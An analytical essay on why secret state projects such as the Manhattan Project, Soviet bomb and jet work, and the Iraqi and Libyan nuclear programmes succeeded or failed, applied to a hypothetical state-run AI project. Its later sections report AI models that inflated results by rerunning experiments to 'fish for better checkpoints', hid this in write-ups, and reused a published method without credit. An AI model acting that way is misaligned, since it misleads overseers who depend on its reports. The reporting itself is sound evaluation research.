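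Beria repeatedly checked what his scientists told him. When Anatoly Alexandrov showed him some plutonium, Beria asked how he could know what it was. Alexandrov told him to feel that it was warm, and Beria said someone could have heated it. At the 1949 test, he stationed a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946, then drove over to ask whether the two explosions looked alike. His methods were crude and insulting, but he was trying to find out whether the bomb was real. Some of the officials overseeing the A-12 did not try to find out whether their cost figures were accurate.

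### Competing Soviet inventors

Unlike the bomb-makers, Soviet engineers looking for a successor to the propeller engine in the 1930s had no known solution to copy, because nobody in the world had one. In *The Market for Inventions*, Harrison counts roughly 30 major projects between 1932 and 1946, including 13 on jet engines, 10 on steam turbines and 7 on rockets. Officials could not tell which designers were right, or even competent, so they gave many of them a little money, paid it in instalments and compared their progress.

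Designers started most of the projects and lobbied until somebody paid, so the rivalry was not mainly a deliberate defence against being cheated, although comparing rivals did give officials better information. Some designers diverted money to work that nobody had yet approved. In one anecdote, the director of a Leningrad institute hid an unofficial atomic-physics laboratory from party inspectors by putting a "Stockroom" sign on the door. By 1942 one rocket department had 26 research topics and only 10 engineers.

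Officials also found it hard to stop a bad project. Harrison gives the example of a project that is expected to cost 100,000 rubles a year for two years and has a 25% chance of producing something worth a million. Officials approve it because its expected value of 250,000 rubles exceeds its cost of 200,000. After two years there is no result. The designers ask for another 100,000, and their chance of success now looks like 20%. The first 200,000 is already spent, so officials compare the further cost of 100,000 with an expected value of 200,000 and pay again. If they had known at the start that the project would take three years, they would have refused, because the total cost of 300,000 would have exceeded the expected value. Designers therefore had a reason to promise quick results.

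There may have been ordinary corruption too. Auditors accused the director of one rocket institute of using bonus schemes to pay off his colleagues and bosses. Harrison warns that there were hardly any rules about bonuses, so nobody can now tell which were improper. The institute's engineers developed successful rocket artillery during the same period.

Harrison argues that good designers kept working mainly out of curiosity and for the credit of being first. The state could take back a salary or a Moscow flat more easily than a reputation among other engineers. Once Germany and Britain had working jets and Soviet designers had to copy them, the government offered large prizes instead. Arkhip Liul'ka, who designed the first Soviet turbojet, received 600,000 rubles in 1948, a hundred times his monthly pay two years earlier. The wish to be first also made designers secretive with each other.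 Vladimir Uvarov, who was working on a gas turbine, told curious naval designers that his work was too secret to show them.

The results were mixed. In 1945 Liul'ka was about where Frank Whittle, the British jet pioneer, had been in 1939. Britain sold the Soviet Union Rolls-Royce jet engines after the war, and the MiG-15, the first Soviet jet fighter to go into mass production, used one of those engine designs. The arrests of 1937 and 1938 had also halted work on rocket aircraft and sent Korolev, who later designed the N1, to a labour camp. Harrison suggests that the terror may have scared off untalented people while the truly driven stayed, but this is speculation, and the police plainly did not single out the untalented for arrest.

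The effort on jet and rocket aircraft probably cost less than $10 million in total. Harrison thinks Soviet engineers could hardly have mastered foreign engines so quickly without their own years of research. The steam turbines, which he studied separately in *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure*, had the same kind of funding but failed because they were the wrong technology. Secrecy and politics therefore do not explain the difference in outcome.

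### What the successes had in common

Five conditions could explain why these programmes worked. None of the three had all of them throughout.

| Condition | Manhattan Project | Soviet bomb | Soviet jets and rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear pass-or-fail test** | Yes | Yes | Yes for a finished engine, no for years before that |
| **Proof that the goal is reachable** | No, only calculations | Yes, from August 1945 | Only in the 1940s, when foreign jets flew |
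| **Professional autonomy** | Yes at Los Alamos, little elsewhere | Some, with Beria's permission | A lot of initiative, interrupted by arrests |
| **First call on resources** | Yes | Yes, from August 1945 | No |
| **Leaders who need the truth** | Yes | Yes, once Stalin wanted the bomb urgently | Partly: they wanted results but could not judge the work |

A pass-or-fail test can limit how long people lie about a project's progress. The A-12's managers could keep giving optimistic reports partly because no aircraft had to fly until 1990, and the steam-turbine engineers had years before anyone could be sure they were wrong. Progress reports that nobody can check are a poor substitute for such a test. But a test does not make a project succeed, and the N1 failed its test four times.

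Proof that a goal is achievable helps but is not necessary, since the Americans built the atomic bomb without it. Such proof helped the Soviet bomb project most, because its leaders did not trust their own experts or spies. China's secret project to build advanced chip-making tools has the same advantage, because the machines it is meant to match already exist abroad.

The clearest difference between the two bomb projects and the N1 is that the bomb projects had first call on resources. But the work on jet engines shows that a state can explore an uncertain technology cheaply and in parallel, then spend heavily once it knows what works. Priority becomes essential when the state has to build thousands of engines or a plutonium industry.

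Professionals had some autonomy in all three programmes, although it took different forms and the Soviet authorities often violated it. Sakharov's hydrogen bomb is the best evidence for it, because a team working without the stolen design did better than a team that had the design.

The leaders' need for the truth is probably the most important condition, but it is also the easiest to infer from the very success it is supposed to explain. There is some independent evidence for it in these cases. The Americans feared a German bomb, and Stalin feared that the United States would use its monopoly to dictate the peace. The Soviet government did not announce its 1949 test until President Truman had revealed it, so propaganda was not its main aim. By contrast, the generals who paid for the N1 hardly wanted a Moon rocket.

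A secret project can create two of these conditions itself if those in charge allow it. It can let cleared staff talk freely inside a guarded site, as Los Alamos did. It can also set hard tests and have people who do not answer to the builders check the results, or have separate teams work on the same problem. Both arrangements need enough qualified people with clearance, who are harder to find in a small country or a narrow specialism.

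A secret state project cannot by itself create proof that its goal is achievable, a supply of money, or leaders who want the truth. The proof has to come from nature or a rival. The money has to come from the government, although secrecy can help protect it from legislators, as it did for Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Beria had accurate reports about the bomb from 1941, but he and Stalin acted on them only after Hiroshima was destroyed.

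## Nuclear weapons programmes compared across countries

Nuclear weapons programmes are a better guide than hand-picked cases to how often secret state projects succeed. Seventeen governments have seriously tried to build a nuclear weapon, mostly in secret, and researchers broadly agree on which ones. In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) found that the later projects did much worse than the earlier ones. The countries in this table come from *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a set of reviews of Hymans's book on the subject, with his reply.

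| Project began | Built a weapon | Did not | Average time for those that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 1970** | United States, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, India | None | About 7 years |
| **Since 1970** | South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea | Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq, Syria (Iran undecided) | About 17 years |

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts a project only if the country's top leaders had clearly committed to producing a bomb. He measures a project's duration up to the first test or, for Israel and Pakistan, up to when they reportedly had usable but untested weapons.

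Later projects took longer than early ones, which is odd because the work should have become easier. By the 1970s most of the scientific secrets of the first bombs were public, and smugglers later sold much of the equipment. If technical difficulty had determined how long the projects took, the early ones would have taken longer.

Iran has been working on its programme since the mid-1980s. In the 1990s, most official American and Israeli estimates were that Iran would have a bomb by 2000, and officials later moved the date to 2005, then 2010, then 2015. In 2026 the nuclear specialist Matthew Bunn argued, according to Russia Matters, that war had set the programme back but made Iran want a weapon more. Iran's slow progress fits the trend, but since the bombing, mismanagement can't be blamed for all of the delay.

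### Why the later projects did worse

Hymans thinks the difference lies in how governments treat their scientists. His argument goes like this:

1. A bomb project needs a large number of highly trained people who cooperate, think for themselves and care about the result.
2. Such people work well when they have enough resources, control over how they do the work, and an emotional commitment to the project, usually out of national pride.
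3. In a legal-rational state, which runs through rules, fixed offices and professional standards, a politician who overrules the experts pays a price for it. Most leaders therefore leave them alone.
4. In a neo-patrimonial state, which runs through personal loyalty and favours, the ruler can interfere easily, and officials expect it. He relies on threats and rewards.
5. The staff then lose their motivation and their standards. They try to please the ruler and avoid blame, so the project slows down or fails.
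6. Most of the early projects were in legal-rational states, and most of the later ones were in neo-patrimonial states.

A neo-patrimonial ruler who badly wants a bomb may do more harm to the weapons programme than one who hardly cares, because he interferes more.

Hymans's theory is mainly about favouritism and misreporting. He lists corruption among the results of political meddling, along with laziness and blame-shifting, but he barely discusses stolen money. Secrecy cannot explain why later projects were slower, since the fast early projects were secret too.

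Hymans also compared the projects' results with an index of government capacity and found a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect match. (His book printed 0.77 by mistake.) The index therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in results. Hymans calls it a very crude measure and relies mostly on case studies.

### Iraq

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme began after Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, in June 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq had no secret weapons programme before the raid. The raid provoked one, though it also forced Iraq to take a slower technical route. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, had put the country's top nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, under house arrest for objecting to the jailing of a colleague. After the raid, Saddam released Jafar and put him in charge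 of the programme.

Most uranium bomb designs need uranium with far more of one rare form than it naturally contains. Jafar's team tried to separate this form with magnets, which bend the paths of lighter atoms more sharply than those of heavier ones. Hymans says the work went well for a while because the raid had stirred the scientists' national pride. Braut-Hegghammer, who reconstructed the programme from archives and interviews, says it made little progress. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she says the leading scientists promised Saddam in 1985 that they would make a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be.

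By 1987 the scientists knew they would miss the deadline. They quarrelled and reorganised the programme, but nobody was willing to tell Saddam. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, headed by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the scientists.

*You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013) recounts how Kamel took over in May 1987 and abruptly switched the programme from magnets to gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it at high speed. He asked Mahdi Obeidi, the leader of the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid to displease Kamel. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the costly rotor cracked in its first test. Kamel also set scientists against each other and made them repeat work that others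 had already finished.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel began a crash programme to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that France and Russia had supplied years earlier. That autumn he told Saddam that Iraq was on the verge of having nuclear weapons, which was untrue. The crash programme had stalled by the end of the Gulf War in 1991. Iraq had spent about $1 billion over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

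Hymans blames these results on too much control from above, but Braut-Hegghammer thinks Saddam usually had too little. In *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016), she writes that the programme's leaders concealed major failures and delays from him and got away with it. Saddam realised they were leaving things out, but he had split the state into competing agencies to protect his own power, and he had nobody who could audit a nuclear programme. Even the notoriously brutal Kamel never carried out his threat to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays.

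Her account fits the years before 1987 better, because the scientists made their vague promise and hid their failure before Kamel arrived. Hymans's account fits the 45-day deadline. The two accounts agree about the false reporting. In *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, a 2012 interview in The Diplomat, Hymans describes warring factions of scientists who worried more about appearing to make progress than about making it. Saddam was in a worse position than Beria, who had qualified people to check what the Soviet bomb-makers told him.

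Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer also disagree about how close Iraq came to building a bomb. International inspectors concluded in 1997 that Iraq might have made one from its own uranium by 1994 at the earliest. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. She says the programme was starting to make progress after its reorganisation, and that Kamel had ignored Saddam's ban on foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. Hymans considers these purchases a blunder because they were so blatant that foreign governments noticed. He thinks the staff were by then too exhausted, cynical and divided to build a bomb.

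The war stopped the work, so nobody can settle this. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq would have needed about 14 years, less than the average for the later projects that succeeded. In that case, mismanagement would have delayed an Iraqi bomb but not prevented it.

### Libya

Libya's programme was far weaker. Muammar Gaddafi, who ruled from 1969, dismantled most of the country's state institutions during the 1970s. Some of the nuclear staff did not come to work because they disliked the commute, and others had taken second jobs because their pay was low. The government could hardly dismiss them because it had too few scientists. It hired Egyptians, who went on strike in 1977 during a conflict between Egypt and Libya and apparently won better conditions.

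Braut-Hegghammer reports that phones, photocopiers and expensive laboratory equipment did not work in Libya's nuclear programme. Technicians left some machines in their packaging because they feared that the unstable electricity supply would ruin them. The Libyans could not filter the cooling water for their Soviet-built research reactor, and sand clogged the pipes. They spent the 1980s trying to build centrifuges but made no progress.

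Gaddafi's government tried to solve these problems by buying nuclear technology, mainly from A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who also sold it to other countries. In 1984 Libya turned down an offer from Khan because its officials did not think they could use what he was selling. *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013) reports that in 1997 Libya ordered a complete plant with 10,000 centrifuges for $100 million to $200 million. When Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its original crates. They estimated that Libya was three to four years away from starting the plant, and it still lacked the people to run it.

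The leaders seem to have understood little of this. VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, reports Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the Libyan authorities unrealistically believed they were only five years from a bomb.

Libya is good evidence that money and equipment cannot replace skilled people, but poor evidence about corruption. The country had few trained scientists, and the regime had to be persuaded to send students abroad to study nuclear science. United Nations sanctions blocked an earlier delivery from Khan in the 1990s. Gaddafi was also unsure that he wanted a bomb, since he was trying to improve relations with the United States and Britain. An honest government with the same small staff and doubts might also have failed.

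### The Soviet and Chinese exceptions

The reviewers in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues agreed that bad management had hurt the later projects, but two doubted that the type of state explained the bad management. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann pointed out that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial when it built its bomb, yet its project was the second most efficient in history. China was also neo-patrimonial, and it tested a bomb in 1964. The United States had the quickest project, but it scores lower on Hymans's index than Britain, France, South Africa and Israel.

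Hymans answered that "institutions are not destiny". He argued that states lie on a spectrum between the two types and can move along it, and that an exceptional manager can protect a project from a bad government. In *Botching the Bomb* he treats the Soviet Union as a bureaucratic state that was good at large scientific projects, even if it did other things badly.

China is Hymans's best example of a manager making the difference. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the bomb project, valued expertise over political reliability and described himself as a servant of the experts. His team finished in nine years, three years ahead of schedule. Hymans argues that China had two factions, one around Mao Zedong, who wanted personal control, and one around President Liu Shaoqi, who wanted a state that ran by rules. The bomb project did well while Liu's side was strong. In 1966 Mao began the Cultural Revolution,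 a campaign against officials and experts, and the authorities sent top scientists from China's nuclear submarine project to work on farms. If Nie's team had finished on schedule instead of early, the same thing would probably have happened to the bomb project.

The case is plausible, but the reasoning could be circular. If researchers can move a state along the spectrum after seeing how its project went, they can make almost any result fit. Hymans accepts that measurement is the main obstacle and wants better indicators of how well states work.

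The small number of cases makes this worse. Fuhrmann lists ten states that scored low on the index: Brazil, China, India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Yugoslavia. Leaving out Iran, four of the nine built a bomb, compared with six of the other seven countries. If the type of state made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight. Hymans considers India a legal-rational state despite its score, because it inherited a strong civil service from British rule. Moving India to the other group lowers the probability to about one in seventeen. Keeping India in its original group and moving the Soviet Union into the neo-patrimonial group, as Fuhrmann would, raises it to about one in five. The result therefore depends heavily on how a single country is classified, although this comparison doesn't include how long the projects took, which Hymans's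 theory is also meant to explain.

The starting date separates successes from failures more cleanly than the index does. China and India scored low, started before 1970 and succeeded. Only two countries that did not score low started later, and of these South Africa succeeded and South Korea failed. Something else that changed around 1970 may therefore explain part of the slowdown.

### Was Saddam really the problem?

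Gaurav Kampani, another of the reviewers, objected to Hymans's reading of Iraq. Saddam did not interfere with his scientists from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani puts much of the blame on Jafar, the chief scientist. Jafar insisted on his own variant of the magnetic method even though a proven one existed. He also compartmentalised the work and restricted contact between colleagues, which made the programme less efficient. If Kampani is right, both secrecy inside the project and interference by the ruler's family damaged Iraq's programme.

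Kampani also asked why Iraq's missile, chemical and biological weapons programmes succeeded under the same government. Hymans welcomed comparing different technologies within one country, but he did not explain in his reply why these programmes succeeded. Perhaps those weapons were easier to build or copy. A corrupt, badly run state may manage a moderately difficult project and fail at a very difficult one, as Kremer's model of multiplying errors would predict, but nobody has shown that this happened in Iraq.

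Hymans replied to the point about Saddam's hands-off years by saying that Saddam "always had his fingers around his nuclear scientists' necks", and that political control became suffocating only under Kamel. A scientist whose colleagues the president has recently jailed may hide a failure even if the president never visits the laboratory. That would explain the silence in 1987, but not why Jafar chose the method he did.

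Kampani concluded that neo-patrimonialism was a necessary but insufficient condition for failure, and Hymans called this a nice summary of his view. Taken literally, this claim means that only neo-patrimonial states fail, which is hard to reconcile with South Korea's case. The weaker claim that such states fail more often fits the record better.

Kampani thinks rulers have more trouble judging experts than motivating them. Argentina's project, which is not among the seventeen, is an extreme example. In 1948 President Juan Perón gave a secret laboratory to Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications. In 1951 Perón publicly announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, but Richter had misread his own experiment. Argentina had competent physicists who could have warned Perón, but he had lost their support by backing Richter. Kampani notes that secrecy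 makes experts harder to judge, because a secret programme sits outside the institutions that normally check what experts tell a government.

Hymans argued that neo-patrimonial states usually take much longer to build a bomb and fail more often, not that they cannot build one. Even so, his theory made him too dismissive of North Korea. In 2012 he called its nuclear capability "measly" and criticised the United States for repeatedly overestimating it. In 2017 North Korea tested a bomb many times more powerful than the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

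### Money, industry and export controls

Poverty does not explain the slowdown. Countries that built a bomb had an average income per person of $3,773 when their projects began, compared with $5,520 in countries that tried and failed (both in 1990 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living). China continued its project through its great famine and later succeeded, while oil-rich Iraq and Libya failed.

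Industrial weakness is a stronger rival explanation. Income is a bad measure of it, because oil can make a country rich without giving it precision workshops, reliable electricity or experienced engineers. Kampani criticises Hymans for ignoring Iraq's shortages of industry and skilled staff, and Libya had obvious shortages of both. The seventeen cases cannot separate the effects of industrial weakness from those of bad government, because a ruler who dismantles his civil service will probably have poor technical schools and power stations too.

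Export controls probably mattered less than people assume, at least at first. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, just as the slowdown began, but Hymans says its inspections and trade restrictions were feeble until the early 1990s. Foreign inspectors and intelligence services missed most of Iraq's programme until after the Gulf War. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can now build basic centrifuges without buying restricted goods. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with only modest technical and human resources. This weakens the case that export controls were the main cause, but it also suggests that centrifuge projects are easier to organise than the Iraqi and Libyan experience implied, though a bomb programme requires more than a working centrifuge. Tighter controls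 did hinder Libya's purchasing in the 1980s, but Libya depended on foreign suppliers more than most.

Fuhrmann thinks Hymans also gives too little weight to how badly leaders wanted the bomb. The United States was fighting the largest war in history when it built the bomb, while Brazil's need for one shrank as its security improved. Hymans replies that he compared only governments that had committed to building a bomb, and that leaders often lose interest because a project is going badly. France succeeded with only lukewarm political support. But Braut-Hegghammer finds that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi ever made nuclear weapons his main priority, and that their commitment rose and fell with wars and troubles at home. A ruler who only half wants a bomb has less reason to replace a loyal but incompetent manager, so weak commitment and bad management may often go together.

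## Which of these limits apply to building AI

Iraq and Libya could buy nuclear equipment more easily than they could find people to run it. A state-run AI project also needs skilled people, but it can get around bad management in ways that Iraq and Libya could not. It can copy a finished model, compare its own model with public rivals, and hand part of the research to AI systems. How much these options help depends on which of the project's inputs are damaged by corruption or secrecy.

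### Compute

For compute, the delay is fairly easy to estimate. Suppose the leading developers' compute grows g-fold each year, and a state-run project would keep pace with them if it did not lose a share s of its own. The project reaches today's frontier level after d years, when growth has made up for the missing share and (1 − s) × g^d = 1. Solving for d gives:

d = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If frontier compute grows fourfold a year, a project that loses half its compute is six months late, and one that loses 90% is about 20 months late. Slower growth makes the delay longer. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forecasting model posted on the forum LessWrong, assumes growth of about 180% a year, which makes g about 2.8. At that rate, a project that loses half its compute is about eight months late.

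Better methods shorten the delay. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated in *Situational Awareness* that improved algorithms were making compute about three times as productive each year. If the project can use the same new methods as everyone else and its compute grows fourfold a year, its effective compute grows nearly 13-fold a year.

| Share of compute lost | Compute grows 2.8-fold a year | Compute grows 4-fold a year | Compute grows 4-fold and the project gets the latest methods |
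|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 0.9 months | 0.5 months |
| 50% | 8.1 months | 6 months | 3.3 months |
| 90% | 26.8 months | 19.9 months | 10.9 months |

Officials who steal a tenth of the chips therefore delay the project by about a month. This fits the earlier argument that theft usually does less harm than bad appointments or false reports.

The formula assumes that all the remaining equipment works. Thousands of chips have to exchange results during a training run, so a faulty network or cooling system bought through corruption could leave many good chips idle. The formula also assumes that compute keeps growing. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, losing half of it would set the project back about 20 months, and if growth stopped, the project would never catch up. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so a project with less of it will discover fewer methods of its own. The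 last column therefore applies only if the project can get its methods from somewhere else.

Secrecy affects compute mainly by complicating construction and purchasing. A hidden project cannot openly rent space in commercial data centres. Aschenbrenner wants data centres with military-base security and no outside network connection, for both training and running models. He thinks this would require new hardware and cluster designs and probably years of preparation. Even a government with enough money for all of this would face that delay.

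### Data

Training tasks whose answers a computer can check take a lot of work to make. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate that each of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*, their test of how well AI systems design experiments, took 30 hours to design and build. People and AI systems also tried to break the tasks before the researchers used them. A contractor paid by the task could save money by skipping this testing and bribing whoever accepts the delivery. An honest laboratory can catch this fairly cheaply by examining a random sample of the tasks.

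Secrecy creates a problem that is harder to fix. ronbodkin cites an argument by the writer Tom Reed that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If Reed is right, a laboratory with no public users will lack data that a commercial company collects through normal business. A government could use its model in ministries and the armed forces, but these cover a narrower range of tasks than the whole economy, and officials may hesitate to complain about a model their superiors are proud of.

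### Can a project fake its results?

Failure is harder to hide in AI than in most engineering. Anyone with access to a finished model can test it on a benchmark, a set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the answers, and compare the result with a public model's. A minister can order this test without publishing anything, so it works even for secret projects. The officials overseeing the A-12 aircraft could not order a comparable test because they had no aircraft to fly.

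But people can cheat on benchmarks. The simplest way is to train the model on the answers. Another is to repeat an experiment until it gives a good score by luck. Suppose a team tries a useless method 20 times and the scores vary at random, following a bell curve. The best run will on average be nearly two standard deviations above the mean. If the team reports only that run, it misleads its superiors even though the score is real.

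AI systems have exaggerated their results without anyone telling them to. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method for the research group Epoch AI. Both models struggled, then reran almost identical training runs and reported inflated results. One described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and the other model's write-up left them out.

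The usual defence is to keep the final test secret from the people who want a good score. In TasteVal, the AI system or person designing the experiments never saw the final test score, and Jaffe and Sherburn have not released the tasks. They also had an AI auditor look for cheating and checked every accusation by hand. A government could also commission secret tests, as long as the laboratory's director did not choose the testers.

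Even an honest score can exaggerate how useful a model is. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index of general ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that one of those two, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, though most feedback from users was negative. A company that releases such a model soon hears complaints from customers, but a secret laboratory that relies on AI graders might believe it had done well.

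Testing is also getting harder as models improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which draws on their work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. If someone falsified the small experiments behind a large training run, a benchmark on the finished model will expose the failure only after the money has been spent.

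### Copying instead of inventing

A badly run organisation can avoid some research by using the results of a well-run one. It can read published papers, download open-weight models (which their developers have released for anyone to run), distil a stronger model, or steal its weights. It doesn't need honest managers of its own to do this, because another organisation has already done the work that required them.

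AI is very different from biological weapons, because someone with a copy of a model's weights, and suitable chips and software, can use it without years of training from experts. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that when the Soviet laboratory Vector was founded in the 1970s with leading virologists from a nearby university, they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. American bioweapons scientists, who started from nothing, told her it had taken them about two decades.

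Using a copied method takes more skill than using a copied model. Owen and Bye gave one of their models the full paper describing the human-designed method they used for comparison, and it still failed to match the paper's results. Experienced human engineers might have succeeded. But a paper can leave out a lot of what readers need to know, as the bioweapons laboratories found with their written procedures.

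There may also be less to copy. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances, and he expected models built from public research to fall behind. He thought the unpublished methods could become as valuable to a rival as having 10 to 100 times more compute. By the formula above, with compute growing fourfold a year, lacking those methods would delay a project by about 20 to 40 months. These figures are guesses by someone arguing for tighter security, but they suggest that losing access to other people's ideas could hurt a project more than losing half its chips.

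Distillation depends on access to the stronger model, which its developer can restrict. It also keeps the copier behind, just as the Soviet computer industry stayed behind IBM by waiting for it to finish each machine. A project that reproduces every public model six months after release will always be at least six months behind, and further behind any models that the leading companies don't release.

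### Are bureaucracies good only at catching up?

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2025) argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI’s Promise* that centralised institutions do well when catching up but badly at the frontier. He draws partly on Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that central planners lack the local knowledge that individuals have. Planners can manage standard operations, but when nobody knows which technology will work, many independent people need to try different approaches, and a central authority tends to fund too few of them.

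His evidence covers several kinds of centralisation. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite but fell behind as computers spread, and Zelenograd, its planned electronics city, could not match the variety of experiments in Silicon Valley. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two thirds of Japan's research spending went on improving production processes. Japan lost ground when the most important innovations moved to software. Postwar planning in France and state-owned firms in Italy helped both countries catch up, but worked less well once the countries had to develop new industries.

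Japan's companies were private, and neither Japan's problems nor France's were mainly about bribery. So Frey's reason to expect weaker state-run AI does not depend on corruption. The same reasoning counts against concentration among private companies. Frey objects to American contracts that stop workers from joining competitors, and to Microsoft and OpenAI's combined share of the commercial market for language models, which was about 70% when he wrote in 2025.

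The nuclear record counts against the first half of his claim. All ten countries that began bomb projects after 1970 were catching up, yet only three have succeeded. Copying requires a minimum of competence, which Libya's government, for example, lacked.

The second half has exceptions too. The Manhattan Project was at the frontier and under military command, and Sakharov's hydrogen bomb was a new design. Both governments kept some of the variety that Frey thinks centralisation destroys. Los Alamos let its scientists argue about the whole bomb, and the Soviet Union had a second team working on a different idea. State direction seems to do most harm at the frontier when it also eliminates competing teams. A single national laboratory would be more vulnerable to this than several state-funded ones.

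Frey's evidence from AI is out of date. He pointed out that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning with visual puzzles, while smaller programs using a different approach had passed 20%. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on a harder version of that test, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Developers changed their training methods as well as using more compute, so the new score doesn't prove that scale alone was enough, but the old scores no longer support a case against large, concentrated projects.

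His observations about China are more useful here. He says officials who were judged on patent counts flooded the registry with low-value filings. Something similar could happen if a ministry judged its AI laboratory on one benchmark. He also thinks Chinese firms without strong political connections, such as the AI company DeepSeek, tend to be the most innovative. But a few successful private firms are too little evidence to tell whether independence made them innovative or talented founders preferred to stay independent.

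### Fewer people to trust

The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, any of whom could have been a spy. With AI systems, a modern project could need far fewer people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI says that humans are "still central" to the work.

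A laboratory whose AI agent succeeds at 46% of tasks can't dismiss 46% of its staff, because someone has to find out which attempts failed. For a task that takes a person three hours, if checking the agent's work takes half an hour and a person redoes every failure from scratch, the average human time is about 2.1 hours, a saving of 29%. If checking takes more than about 1.4 hours, the agent saves no time.

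Tests outside OpenAI also find that AI speeds up well-defined work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, each using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older one achieved in eight. This is the gain from a better assistant, and the gain over having no assistant could be larger.

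Whole research projects have proved harder for AI models. Owen and Bye gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to find a new training technique. They compared the results with a human-designed method published in a paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after they allowed for its slower training and excluded the inflated part of its gain. Fable 5's technique did not help. Two newer models, which already knew of the published method, did better but fell short of it.

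Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. The agents handled the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

OpenAI's figures are compatible with Epoch's because OpenAI counted short tasks that a researcher had already defined, while Epoch tested whether a model could run a project from beginning to end. OpenAI was assessing its own products, and Epoch used only one target method, so neither result is definitive. Together they suggest that a state-run project could replace many junior engineers before it could replace the people who decide what to work on.

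Using AI for the junior work would reduce some of the damage from corruption. An agent has no relatives to find jobs for, and the security police do not need to investigate its family. But Epoch's agents exaggerated their results without bribes, bonuses or fear of arrest, and one of the newer models based its method on the published one without saying so. A laboratory that replaces people with such agents will still receive false reports and will need honest people to check them. A few bad checkers could do a lot of harm, like the corrupt inspectors in the earlier example based on Kremer's model.

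### Who chooses the research

Whether favouritism still matters depends on how soon AI can replace senior researchers' judgement. It may already have done so in designing experiments. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn gave a model a fixed problem and let it propose one experiment after another, while a separate AI system did the coding. Twenty-four human experts attempted the same tasks under the same conditions, and the best attempt on each task set the standard. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 beat that standard. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

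These tasks had clear scores and quick feedback, and the models did not choose the problem. Current models look weaker at choosing problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

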